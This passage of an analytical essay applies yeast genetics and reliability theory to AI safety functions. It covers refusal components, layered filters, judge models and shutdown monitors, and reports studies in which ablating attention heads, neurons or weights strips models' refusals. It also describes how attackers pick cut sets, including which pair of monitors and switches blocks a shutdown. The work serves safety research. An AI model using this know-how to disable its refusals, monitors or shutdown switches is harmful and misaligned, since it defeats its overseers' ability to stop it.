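A language model that loses its refusals usually keeps its other abilities, so its safety function may have joint necessity without host dependence. This arrangement is fragile because an attacker who disables any one component defeats the whole safety function and still has a capable model. Others may not notice, because the model still does its ordinary work.

With host dependence or enforced halting added, anyone who breaks the safety function also loses the use of the system. If the safety function fails by accident, the result is an outage instead of unprotected operation.

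The host's dependence on the safety function limits the harm here, not joint necessity. The elevator shows that a host can depend on a safety function with plenty of backups, so that a single fault causes neither danger nor an outage. Joint necessity removes any state between full protection and none. If a function has three backups, someone can remove all three and leave a system that works normally on one last layer of protection. With both joint necessity and host dependence, damage to any component shows up at once. An engineer might want that if they worry more about unnoticed erosion of the protection than about downtime.

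Yeast has safety functions that resemble refusal more closely than the proteasome or the exocyst does. Before a cell divides, checkpoints can halt the process if something has gone wrong. *A Cell Biological Perspective on Past, Present and Future Investigations* (Joglekar, 2016) reviews their discovery. A yeast cell without *RAD9*, a checkpoint gene found early on, divides normally but fails to stop when its DNA is damaged. Researchers later discovered a second checkpoint by looking for mutants that kept going when a drug had wrecked the spindle, the set of fibers that pulls the chromosomes apart. They found several genes, each necessary for the halt.

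Under normal conditions, a cell can survive without this checkpoint, which halts division when a chromosome is loose. *Phosphorylation of the Yeast γ-Tubulin Tub4 Regulates Microtubule Function* notes that the checkpoint genes *MAD2* and *BUB2* are dispensable until the cell's microtubules, the fibers that form the spindle, become defective. In *Bub3 reads phosphorylated MELT repeats to promote spindle assembly checkpoint signaling*, normal cells stopped when researchers gave them a spindle poison, while cells without the protein Bub3 copied their DNA and budded again. In engineering terms, the checkpoint failed open, because the cell has no other mechanism that halts division when the checkpoint is missing.

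Even here, losing different components can have different effects. Cells need both Bub1 and Mad3 for the spindle checkpoint, but *Parallel reorganization of protein function in the spindle checkpoint pathway* reports a detectable increase in the loss of a test chromosome only in cells without Bub1. The loss appeared in 29 of 65 colonies without Bub1, 5 of 177 without Mad3, and 3 of 131 normal colonies. One explanation is that Bub1 has a second job in ordinary cell division, much as Sdh3 belongs to two complexes.

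A second job of this kind could mislead AI researchers. Disabling a refusal component may damage a model's reasoning only because the component also does something else that the reasoning needs. Researchers could then mistakenly conclude that the reasoning depends on refusal. An attacker who found another way to do the second job could remove the refusal without damaging the reasoning.

### The argument from yeast to AI

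Someone who wanted to use the yeast evidence as a guide to AI might argue as follows:

1. In yeast, the subunits of a complex tend to be essential or dispensable together.
2. They do so because the complex works as a unit, which the cell either needs or does not.
3. The components of an AI safety function also work as a unit.
4. So the components of an AI safety function probably stand or fall together.
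5. So engineers should build them that way.

The yeast experiments support the first premise as a tendency with many exceptions. They also support the explanation in the second fairly well, since whole complexes can be essential in one species but not in another, and bypass mutations can make several subunits dispensable at once. The argument runs into problems when it is extended to AI.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the philosopher Mary Hesse's standard way to assess such an analogy. Hesse distinguished horizontal relations, the similarities between two domains, from vertical relations, which connect features within one domain. Here a horizontal relation links a protein subunit to a refusal component, and a vertical relation links the loss of a subunit to the death of the cell. Hesse held that a scientific analogy is acceptable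 only if it meets three requirements.

The domains must share observable properties. Proteins and attention heads share almost none, and their resemblance is formal in that both are removable parts of a larger working whole. The encyclopedia entry considers this requirement too narrow, because mathematicians and physicists have reasoned well from purely formal analogies. But formal resemblances are easy to find. In an example the entry takes from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, "has the same color as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but this gives no reason to think that congruent line segments do. Likewise, calling both a protein complex and a set of refusal components "modules" supports no inference from one to the other unless there is a shared reason for them to fail as wholes.

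Hesse's causal condition concerns that reason. In yeast, losing a subunit stops the complex from working, which deprives the cell of something it needs and kills it. In a language model, disabling a component may cause a loss of refusal, but the effects usually end there. The entry objects that the condition is too strict in general, since Benjamin Franklin reasonably expected lightning to behave like laboratory electricity without knowing of a causal connection. That objection doesn't help the argument here, because Franklin did not know whether the link existed, whereas there is good evidence that models can function without refusing.

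The remaining requirement is that no essential feature of the source is known to be missing from the target. Physicists once modeled heat as a fluid, and on Hesse's view that analogy became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved. The entry replies that what counts as essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw, which seems right. In this case, a model keeps working after it loses its refusals, which rules out any inference about host dependence but has no bearing on whether refusal itself needs all its components.

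So the analogy has to be judged one relation at a time. Joint necessity can be judged by two conditions from a later account by Paul Bartha, which the entry also describes: a clear connection in the source and no critical difference in the target. In yeast, the connection is that many subunits do something in the complex that no other protein does. It is unknown in advance whether refusal components are irreplaceable in the same way, and the heavy redundancy among attention heads is a reason to doubt it. The fourth step of the argument is therefore a hypothesis worth testing, but only for joint necessity.

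### Evolution, training and attack

Cells and language models also acquire their structure differently. Natural selection and training both favor internal structures only through their effects. But mutations keep damaging cells as they evolve, and a cell that loses a vital complex leaves no descendants. Ordinary training rewards a model for refusing in the examples it sees, but doesn't disable refusal components to check whether the model still refuses. Losing its refusals also doesn't make a model any harder to copy.

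Evolution can also make components necessary without making anything better. In *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine* (2012), Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues traced how this happened in a pump that moves protons across membranes. The pump contains a ring of six proteins. Animals build the ring from two kinds of protein, but fungi need three. The researchers inferred the sequences of the ancestral proteins, synthesized their genes and put them into modern yeast. The ancient ring, made from two kinds of protein, could replace the modern ring made from three.

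The third protein arose when a gene duplicated. At first the two copies were interchangeable, so the ring could do without either one, although neither could pump protons without the rest of the ring. Each copy then lost the ability to bind in some of the positions the ancestor could fill, so the ring came to need both. A single change in the ancestral protein abolished its ability to do one copy's job, and a different single change greatly reduced its ability to do the other's. Finnigan and colleagues found no evidence that the extra protein had gained a new function.

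Biologists call this kind of process constructive neutral evolution. *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues, 2021) describes how a spare part makes a defect elsewhere harmless, the defect spreads by chance, and the spare part becomes indispensable. Selection then preserves the part, though it never favored the change. The paper cautions that most proposed examples remain speculative. Hemoglobin contrasts with this process because when its ancestor went from two subunits to four, the new arrangement immediately had useful properties, including cooperation between the subunits in binding oxygen.

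Joint necessity in a complex may therefore be an advantage, an accident, or some of each. In a University of Chicago article, *Scientists use 'molecular time travel' to recreate evolution of complexity* (2012), Joseph Thornton, who worked on the proton pump study, described such complexes as "cobbled together during evolution by tinkering, degradation, and good luck". This weakens the case for engineers copying yeast. Even a clear benefit to yeast would not show that they should, because a population of millions of cells can survive losing the ones with a broken complex, while a hospital may have only one system to rely on.

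The deletion project also differed from an attack because the researchers went through the genes one by one, whether or not a deletion was likely to do harm. An attacker looks for the weakest component, tries combinations, and keeps working on the system afterward. If one component in ten is critical, an attacker who can find it will hit it every time, compared with a tenth of the time for random deletions.

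The bypass experiments, in which some yeast cells adapted to the loss of a supposedly essential gene, are a better guide to tampering. *Experimental evolution of gene essentiality in bacteria* also found adaptation in bacteria that had lost F1Fo-ATPase, an enzyme complex that earlier studies had reported as essential in every streptococcal species tested. The bacteria became fitter over successive rounds of growth, partly through extra copies of the genes for another ATPase. A host that depends on a component when it is lost may therefore not stay dependent on it. Similarly, a model whose abilities collapse along with its refusals might recover those abilities with more training.

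### Tests that carry over

The comparison with yeast gives researchers ways to find out how a given safety function is built, provided they test each relation separately. It gives no reason to build safety functions one way or another.

| Relation | What to disable | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Joint necessity | Each component in turn | Whether protection falls below the adequate level |
| Obligate dependence | All components except one, for each in turn | Whether any protection remains |
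| Host dependence | The whole safety function and any stopping device | Whether ordinary abilities survive, at once and after further training |
| Enforced halting | The safety function, then the stopping device too | Whether the system stops, and how easily someone can restart it |

*ApproxBrain* (2026) examined a published computer model of the neurons that control walking and found that removing any one of three neurons did exactly as much damage as removing all three. Replacing any of the three with its partner of the same type, which looks like a natural backup, failed just as badly. The study also found that a reduced circuit could look adequate on average and still do poorly in its worst trial. For a safety function, the worst trial matters more than the average because an attacker will look for it.

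*Perturbation Probing* (2026), by contrast, disabled the 50 neurons that ranked highest for safety in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model. The wording of the model's replies changed, but it produced no harmful content. Perhaps other components took over, or perhaps those neurons affected only how the model phrased a refusal.

Tests on pairs of components can help tell such explanations apart. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) describes an artificial network in which the correct explanations are known. Its 24 components include redundant pairs, where damage appears only when both are gone, and complementary pairs, which contribute only while both are active. A few others have a standby duplicate that restores the function only after someone switches it in, so a test that just removes components would miss it.

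Researchers who borrow the yeast formula for pairs also need to check the sign of the result, which can change with the outcome they measure. Suppose a model refuses every harmful request when intact, but only 20 per cent after losing component A, component B or both. If refusal rate replaces growth in the formula, the interaction is 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = +0.16, which points to joint necessity, as it would in yeast. If the researchers instead measure the attack success rate and expect separate harms to add up, the same experiment gives 0.8 − (0.8 + 0.8) = −0.8.

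Another open question is which components belong to the module. In Qwen3-4B, the neuron that mattered most for safety in general did not rank among the top 500 for prompts about suicide, although the two sets of important neurons mostly overlapped. Refusal may be one safety function or several that share parts, and a component that is necessary for one kind of request may be irrelevant to another.

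## How the arrangement of parts changes the chance of failure

Joint necessity and redundancy describe what happens to a safety function when it loses a component. How often the function fails also depends on how reliable each component is. Reliability theory, a branch of engineering mathematics, is used to calculate the probability of failure from the arrangement of the components and the reliability of each one.

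### Series, parallel and voting

A structure function takes a list with a 1 for each component that works and a 0 for each that has failed, and returns 1 if the whole system works and 0 if it doesn't. The level of protection S(X), used earlier to define joint necessity, becomes a structure function once every level below the threshold t counts as failure.

In *Structure functions and minimal path sets*, Marichal (2014) assumes that a system works when every component works, that it fails when every component has failed, and that repairing a component never makes a working system fail. The Clr6 complexes in fission yeast violate the last assumption, because restoring a lost subunit of one complex can kill a cell that lacks parts of the other.

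*Constructive covers of a finite set* (2020) defines the two basic arrangements. In a series system, the structure function is the minimum of the components' states, so the system fails if any component fails. In a parallel system, it is the maximum, so the system works as long as one component works. A module with joint necessity is a series system, and a module in which any one component suffices is a parallel system.

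Suppose each of *n* components fails with probability *q*, and one failure makes another no more or less likely. A series system works only if all *n* components work, which happens with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. It therefore fails with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

Five components that each fail 1 per cent of the time give 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. A parallel system fails only if every component does, with probability

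*q*ⁿ

A parallel system of three components that each fail 10 per cent of the time has a 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, chance of failing. It fails about one-fiftieth as often as the series system, even though its components are ten times as likely to fail.

Voting systems lie between these extremes. A *k*-out-of-*n* system, one of the standard cases in *Reliability analysis of semicoherent systems through their lattice polynomial descriptions* (2008), works as long as at least *k* of its *n* components work. The three smoke detectors that sound a siren only when two of them detect smoke form a two-out-of-three system. If each detector fails 10 per cent of the time, the system fails when exactly two fail, which can happen in three ways, or when all three do:

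3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That is 2.8 per cent. In general, a *k*-out-of-*n* system fails when at least *n* − *k* + 1 components fail, with probability

Σ C(*n*, *j*) *q*ʲ (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over *j* from *n* − *k* + 1 to *n*

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* components from *n*. Setting *k* to *n* gives the series formula, and setting it to 1 gives the parallel one.

### Missed harm and wrongful blocking

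On these figures, the parallel arrangement is less likely to fail. But a filter can also fail by blocking a harmless request, and an arrangement that reduces one kind of error usually increases the other.

Suppose three filters each miss 10 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. The designer chooses how many filters must flag a request before the system blocks it.

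| Filters that must object | Harmful requests missed (per cent) | Harmless requests blocked (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1 | 5.9 |
| Any two | 2.8 | 0.12 |
| All three | 27.1 | 0.0008 |

If any filter can block a request, a harmful one gets through only when all three miss it, so the filters are in parallel against missed harm. A harmless request gets through only when all three approve it, so they are in series against wrongful blocking, and 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent, of harmless requests are blocked. If all three must object to block a request, the filters are in series against missed harm and in parallel against wrongful blocking.

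The 5.9 per cent figure assumes that the filters make mistakes independently. Together they would block 2 per cent of harmless requests if all three blocked the same ones, and 6 per cent if no two blocked the same one. Overlap in these mistakes therefore helps honest users, but overlap in the harmful requests that the filters miss would weaken the protection.

Harmful requests are usually rare, so even a low rate of wrongful blocking can stop more harmless requests than harmful ones. Out of a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, a system that lets any single filter block would miss about one harmful request and turn away about 59,000 harmless ones. Requiring two filters to object would miss 28 and turn away about 1,200. An operator might accept the first arrangement for requests about building weapons, but hardly anyone would accept it for rude jokes.

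Designers can choose a voting rule only for components that give a verdict, such as classifiers, monitors and human reviewers. For example, they can let any weapons classifier block a reply on its own but require two classifiers to agree before the system blocks an insult. They have no such choice for the program that collects the verdicts or the switch that stops the reply. If either fails to act, the system can't block the reply, however many filters flag it. Both are therefore in series with the filters against missed harm under every voting rule, unless the designer adds a spare.

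Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured how stacking seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight chatbot, affects refusals of harmless prompts. They used 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, so the refusal rates are much higher than ordinary users would see. The model refused 8 per cent of the prompts without any safeguards, and between 8 and 39 per cent with one safeguard at a time. For 60 per cent of the prompts, at least one of these single-safeguard versions refused. If their refusals had been independent, the figure would have been 81 per cent, so their mistakes overlapped.

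But the assembled stack refused 83 per cent, including 23 prompts that the model had not refused with any single safeguard in place. Two of the seven safeguards change how the model produces its reply, and together they led to refusals that neither caused alone. The formulas above cannot account for this because they assume that a component behaves the same whether or not the others are present.

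### Failures with a shared cause

The parallel system's 0.1 per cent chance of failure also depends heavily on its components failing independently. The usual correction for common-cause failure is the beta-factor model, which *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces to K. N. Fleming in 1975. The model assumes that a fraction β of each component's failures affect every component at once and that the rest occur independently.

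Take the three parallel components that each fail 10 per cent of the time, and suppose β is one-tenth. Each component then has a 1 per cent chance of failing from the shared cause and about a 9 per cent chance of failing by itself. The system fails if the shared cause strikes, or if all three components fail separately:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09³ ≈ 0.011

The result is about 1.1 per cent, roughly eleven times the earlier figure. Almost all of it comes from the shared cause, so a fourth component would lower it only to about 1.01 per cent, and adding more could never bring it below 1 per cent.

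The same shared cause raises the two-out-of-three system's failure rate only from 2.8 to about 3.3 per cent. As Rausand and Lundteigen point out, the shared-cause term doesn't depend on the voting rule, because the model assumes that a common cause disables every component. This assumption is too pessimistic when the cause affects only some of them.

In a series system, shared causes lower the system's failure rate, because components that fail together bring the system down once instead of several times. With β at one-tenth, the five necessary components that each fail 1 per cent of the time give a system failure rate of about 4.5 per cent instead of 4.9. If all their failures were shared, the rate would be 1 per cent.

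The beta-factor model describes similar components. For two layers with different failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give an exact formula for how often both fail on the same input:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The correlation between the two layers' failures, ρ, is zero if the failures are independent. If each layer fails 10 per cent of the time, both fail together 1 per cent of the time when ρ is zero and 4.6 per cent of the time when ρ is 0.4.

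Engineers look for what components share, such as software, maintenance staff or location. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist of 37 questions in IEC 61508, an international safety standard, that yields a β between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors, but they say its scores seem somewhat arbitrary. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) suggests making shared failures less likely by using protective systems that measure different physical quantities or draw on different power sources.

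McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, consider shared training data the most obvious link between AI systems, since two models trained on the same data will probably have similar limitations. Two safeguards adapted from the same underlying model may also inherit the same weakness. McDermid and colleagues are especially doubtful about relying on one AI system's judgment that another is safe, unless the two are different models with different training data.

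### How independent are AI safety layers?

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers of defence for generative AI but nobody works out how much each layer helps. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, worked this out for the checks that decide whether an AI agent may carry out an action, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the action's text. The others were "judges", general-purpose language models that read the action and give a verdict.

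Yang tested the rules and the judges on 1,119 actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The rules missed 13.4 per cent of these and one judge missed 10.5 per cent. If their errors had been independent, 1.4 per cent would have got past both, and 1.3 per cent did. For two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent, independent errors would have meant that 1.1 per cent got past both, but 5.2 per cent did. In the beta-factor model, that corresponds to a β of about 46 per cent, far above the range that the IEC 61508 checklist gives for sensors.

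To express this as a number of layers, Yang asked how many independent layers would produce the observed result:

number of layers = ln *P* / ln *g*

where *P* is the rate at which all the layers miss together and *g* is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. For the two judges this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Across all the pairs, two judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. These ranges count an action as missed if a check merely referred it to a human.

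Using judges from different companies helped little. A judge from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek were together worth about 1.3 independent layers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that the errors of more accurate models are more correlated. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to over 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the two have no publicly stated connection.

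Yang's results do not show that every rule-based filter doubles the protection. Yang found no detectable correlation between the rules' errors and the judges' errors in the combined data, but could not establish that they were independent. The rules missed 53 per cent of a set of cloud-computing actions they had not been written to cover. On another team's collection, where every check missed most cases, the rules' errors were only about halfway between complete overlap with the judges' errors and independence from them.

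Improving one layer does not necessarily improve the whole stack. An extra set of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's own misses by 20 per cent, but the stack caught nothing new because the judges already caught those cases. Another judge referred 47 of the 560 actions to a human. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8 per cent if they didn't. The judge and the human reviewer are in series for those 47 actions, so a referral catches nothing unless someone reads it.

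Two layers can make the same errors without sharing a flaw, because some cases may be harder for every layer. Yang attributed between 32 and 62 per cent of the judges' excess joint misses to such difficulty, depending on the method. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same automated attack several times on a model without safeguards, and the success of individual requests had a correlation of 0.62 between runs. No pair of their safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. The cause matters to a designer because a different kind of filter may remove a shared flaw but may do little about requests that are hard for any filter.

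A vote among models can also fail when they make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) asked 15 models multiple-choice questions and took the most common answer. If each model were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. The actual vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

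### Seven alignment techniques and their shared weaknesses

The layers in those experiments check what a model receives or does. Developers also layer alignment techniques, which aim to make a model behave as people intend in the first place. Dung and Mai (2026) asked in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether these techniques would fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai start from James Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which each protection against accidents is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up, and defence in depth relies on this. In Dung and Mai's example, ten independent techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion. If their failures coincided perfectly, they would all fail together one time in ten, so nine of the ten would add nothing.

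Dung and Mai chose seven conditions, or failure modes, that might defeat a technique:

- Cost: developers are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or loss of performance.
- Capability: AI abilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models begin early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems cooperate to undermine the technique.
- Emergent misalignment: training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in many other areas.
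- Evaluation: judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it.
- Generalization: what a model learns from alignment training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways.

For each of the 49 combinations of technique and condition, they used the technique's design and published research to judge whether the condition would leave a non-negligible chance of failure. Their results table marks the technique in each combination as vulnerable, not vulnerable or unclear.

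| Technique | How it works | Vulnerable to | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) | Rewards replies that people rate highly | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization | |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | Uses an AI's ratings, guided by written principles | The same five, and collusion | |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgments | The same five, and collusion | |
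| Debate | Has two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalization | Cost |
| Representation engineering | Finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalization | |
| Scientist AI | Builds a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | Cost | Capability, collusion |
| Iterated amplification | Has a person split hard tasks among AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the results | Cost, generalization | |

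RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization have identical results, and RLHF differs from them only on collusion, because its ratings come from people. These three techniques take the fewest resources to add to current models. Dung and Mai say the results overlap because all three share a training process and rely on checking being easier than doing.

Scientist AI and iterated amplification share the fewest weaknesses with this group, but both are expensive. Debate and representation engineering cost less and complement each other, since generalization is the only weakness marked for both. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them, though they know of nobody who has built debate into a highly capable general system.

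The table is more useful for suggesting hypotheses about which techniques fail together than for measuring correlation. It gives no probabilities for any of the conditions, and two techniques that are both vulnerable to deception might still fail against different models. Cost differs from the other weaknesses because it might deter developers from using a technique but doesn't make the technique fail once they use it. Choosing different failure modes could also change which techniques look alike.

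Some judgments also differ between the paper's table and its text. Dung and Mai mark iterated amplification as safe from deception and collusion in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. They call capability a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but leave this unclear in the table. They describe their analysis as exploratory and call for experiments. The strong overlap among RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization is the most believable result, because these techniques are known to work in similar ways.

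### What an attacker looks for

The calculations so far have treated failures as accidents. Someone who wants a safety function to fail will look for its cut sets, which are groups of components whose joint failure brings the system down. A cut set is minimal if the system could survive the loss of any smaller group within it. A series system of five components has five minimal cut sets of one component each. A parallel system of three components has one minimal cut set, which contains all three.

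In less regular systems, the cut sets can be hard to spot. Suppose a company has two monitors and two switches for shutting down an AI agent. Monitor A can trigger only switch A, while monitor B can trigger either switch. One of Marichal's examples has this structure. Losing both monitors or both switches prevents a shutdown. Losing monitor B and switch A also prevents it, even though one monitor and one switch still work, because monitor A cannot trigger switch B.

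No single failure disables this system, but three of the six pairs of failures do. Two random failures therefore prevent a shutdown half the time, while an attacker who knows the wiring and can disable any two components succeeds every time. The gap grows with the size of the system. If only one pair among 20 components disables the system, two random failures have a 1 in 190 chance of being that pair, but the attacker still needs to disable only two components.

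Disabling three poorly protected components may take less work than disabling one that is well guarded, so the smallest cut set is not always the easiest to attack. Shared weaknesses also make a large cut set easier to attack. If one trick defeats all three filters in a parallel system, defeating them takes no more effort than defeating a single filter. An attacker who knows the trick can trigger this common-cause failure at will, even if it happens by accident only 1 per cent of the time.

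Many attackers cannot disable any safety component but can choose what to ask. If the three filters jointly miss 0.1 per cent of harmful requests, someone who sends 1,000 independently varied ones has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past all three. If the filters always give the same verdict on the same request, a request that gets through will work again whenever the attacker repeats it. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that reliability models assume a fixed distribution of demands on a system, whereas here an opponent chooses them.

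The researchers attacked each safeguard in their stack separately and also attacked the stack as a whole. With the strongest safeguard removed, a separate model trained to spot harmful content, the other six together let through attacks on 57 per cent of the harmful test requests. The best of the six let through 65 per cent on its own, and the six individual results had predicted 47 per cent for the combination. Stacking the six therefore brought less than half of the predicted improvement.

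One automated attack succeeded against the strongest safeguard 3 per cent of the time. A second attack succeeded 19 per cent of the time, although it tried about one-thirtieth as many candidate prompts and did much worse than the first against every other safeguard.

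## Whether safety functions inside language models fail as a whole

An operator who builds three filters around a model knows how they are connected and can choose the right formula. Nobody has mapped the connections between the parts inside a model that produce refusals, so researchers disable parts and check what the model still refuses. Their experiments show that refusal often depends on a small share of a model. This is a weaker claim than modular essentiality, which few of the experiments test.

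### What would count as modular essentiality

Biologists identified yeast's complexes and its essential genes in separate experiments, so the match between the two was a discovery. A comparable test on a language model would have three steps:

1. Group the candidate components by something other than their effect on refusal, such as which attention heads feed into one another.
2. Ablate each component alone and record how much refusal the model loses.
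3. Shuffle the recorded losses among the components many times, and check whether losses within the real groups are more alike than losses within the shuffled ones.

The model would show modular essentiality if most components in some groups were necessary for refusal, while most components in other groups were not.

Most researchers instead estimate how much each component contributes to refusal, then disable the top scorers together. A large loss shows that refusal depends on the selected set, but it does not show much about the individual components, because they were chosen for their importance and disabling them together hides what each one does. Similarly, deleting a hundred essential genes together would not show that their proteins form a complex. Disabling an equal number of random components is a useful control, but it does not replace the first two steps.

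*Perturbation Probing* cites the clearest result for a single component. Zhou and colleagues disabled one attention head in Llama-2, an open-weight model from Meta, and the attack success rate rose from 4 to 64 per cent. That head is the nearest thing in a language model to an essential gene. Modular essentiality depends on whether the heads it works with are essential too.

### Disabling parts in pairs

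As in yeast, testing pairs can distinguish a useless component from one that has a backup. Suppose an intact model refuses every harmful request in a test. The refusal rates below are invented:

| Relation between A and B | Without A (per cent) | Without B (per cent) | Expected without both (per cent) | Found without both (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 80 | 70 | 56 | 56 |
| Joint dependence | 40 | 40 | 16 | 40 |
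| Redundancy | 98 | 97 | 95 | 10 |

The expected rate is the product of the two single rates, as in the yeast formula. A measured rate above this product points to joint dependence, and a lower one points to redundancy. In the joint-dependence row, the remaining refusals come from elsewhere in the model.

*Perturbation Probing* reports the effects of disabling pairs of neurons in Qwen3-4B, the small model in which disabling 50 neurons changed the wording of refusals. The effects were measured with a score for how strongly the model favored opening words typical of refusal over those typical of compliance. Because contributions to a score add up, disabling two independent neurons should lower it by the sum of their separate losses. Among pairs of high-ranking neurons with measurable effects, the joint loss differed from that sum by about 2 per cent on average. The neurons' effects were therefore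 nearly additive, unlike those of the subunits of a protein complex, and the neurons were neither backups for one another nor jointly necessary.

Small contributions from many neurons can still produce all-or-nothing behavior, because a reply either refuses or it doesn't. For example, if ten neurons each add 10 points to a refusal score and the model refuses whenever the total is above 45, removing any five has no visible effect, but removing a sixth ends refusal. To someone who recorded only refusals, the remaining neurons would seem to compensate for the first five losses and then fail together at the sixth, even though none of them changed its contribution when others were removed.

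Something like this may explain a result from a smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, on correcting a user's false statements. The intact model corrected 14 of 16. It corrected one fewer with one neuron disabled, two fewer with another disabled, and five fewer with both disabled. *Perturbation Probing* describes the neurons as cooperating. Partial redundancy or a threshold would also produce a joint loss greater than the sum of the separate losses, and 16 prompts are too few to decide between these explanations.

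### A collapse that needs four losses

Testing pairs can also miss a backup. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose loss destroys the ability to use language. They ranked neurons by their sensitivity to noise in the input and disabled increasing numbers of them until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose at least tenfold. Disabling between three and 45 neurons was enough. In three models with about 70 billion weights each, scores on seven tests, from mathematics to programming, fell to zero.

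In two small Llama models the set had four members, and Qin and colleagues tried every combination of them:

| Neurons disabled | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 | 13.4 to 13.7 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 | 13.9 to 14.2 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 | 15.4 to 30.2 |
| All four | about 1,586,000 | about 387,000 |

Qin and colleagues call this a cooperative dependency. Here it counts as redundancy, because any one of the four neurons is enough to keep the model's language largely intact. The group fails only when all four are removed, whereas a complex with joint necessity fails when it loses any one component. The results for pairs in the table do not predict this collapse. A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence for modular essentiality unless one knows how many components had to be removed to cause it.

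### How small a share refusal depends on

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) found early evidence that a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its other abilities, in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*. They searched the chat versions of Llama-2 for weights that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. In the 7-billion-weight model, removing such weights, fewer than 3 per cent of the total, brought the attack success rate close to 100 per cent. Average accuracy on six ordinary tests fell from 58 per cent but stayed above 50 per cent. Under deliberate attacks, removing less than 1 per cent of the weights was enough to bring the success rate close to 100 per cent.

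Wei and colleagues suggested that this sparsity might explain why refusal is so fragile. But 3 per cent of 7 billion weights is about 200 million, and the experiment removed the selected weights all at once, so it did not show whether any one of them, or any thousand, was necessary.

Attention heads are larger and fewer than individual neurons, so it is more significant if refusal depends on a small number of them. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, ranked the heads of four Llama and Qwen models by their contribution to the refusal direction and disabled the highest-ranking ones. Disabling a moderate number substantially increased harmful replies. With 50 of its 1,024 heads disabled, Llama-3 gave a detailed answer to a request about poisoning. In Llama-2, several heads ranked near the top for all 50 harmful requests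 in the test, so the model seems to rely on some of the same heads whatever the request. Huang and colleagues took this concentration as a reason to train models to spread refusal over more heads.

Some of the machinery for refusing harmful requests exists before any safety training. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied three models that had been through only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. These models already refused between 16 and 48 per cent of the harmful requests in one test set. In each model, they found a circuit, a connected subset of components, that made up less than 1 per cent of the model. On a second test set, disabling the circuit almost eliminated refusals and raised the attack success rate, which had been between 33 and 48 per cent, to about 90 per cent. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen neurons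 raised it much less.

Disabling safety components does not always remove all of a model's resistance to attack. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models*, Shi, Shen and colleagues (2026) disabled the neurons they had linked to safety in Qwen3-VL-8B, which accepts images as well as text. Across ten languages, the average attack success rate rose from 31 to 51 per cent when the harm lay mainly in the image and from 20 to 58 per cent when it lay mainly in the text. Disabling random neurons had far less effect. The damaged model still resisted more than 40 per cent of the attacks, which suggests either that other components also protect it or that the selection missed some important neurons.

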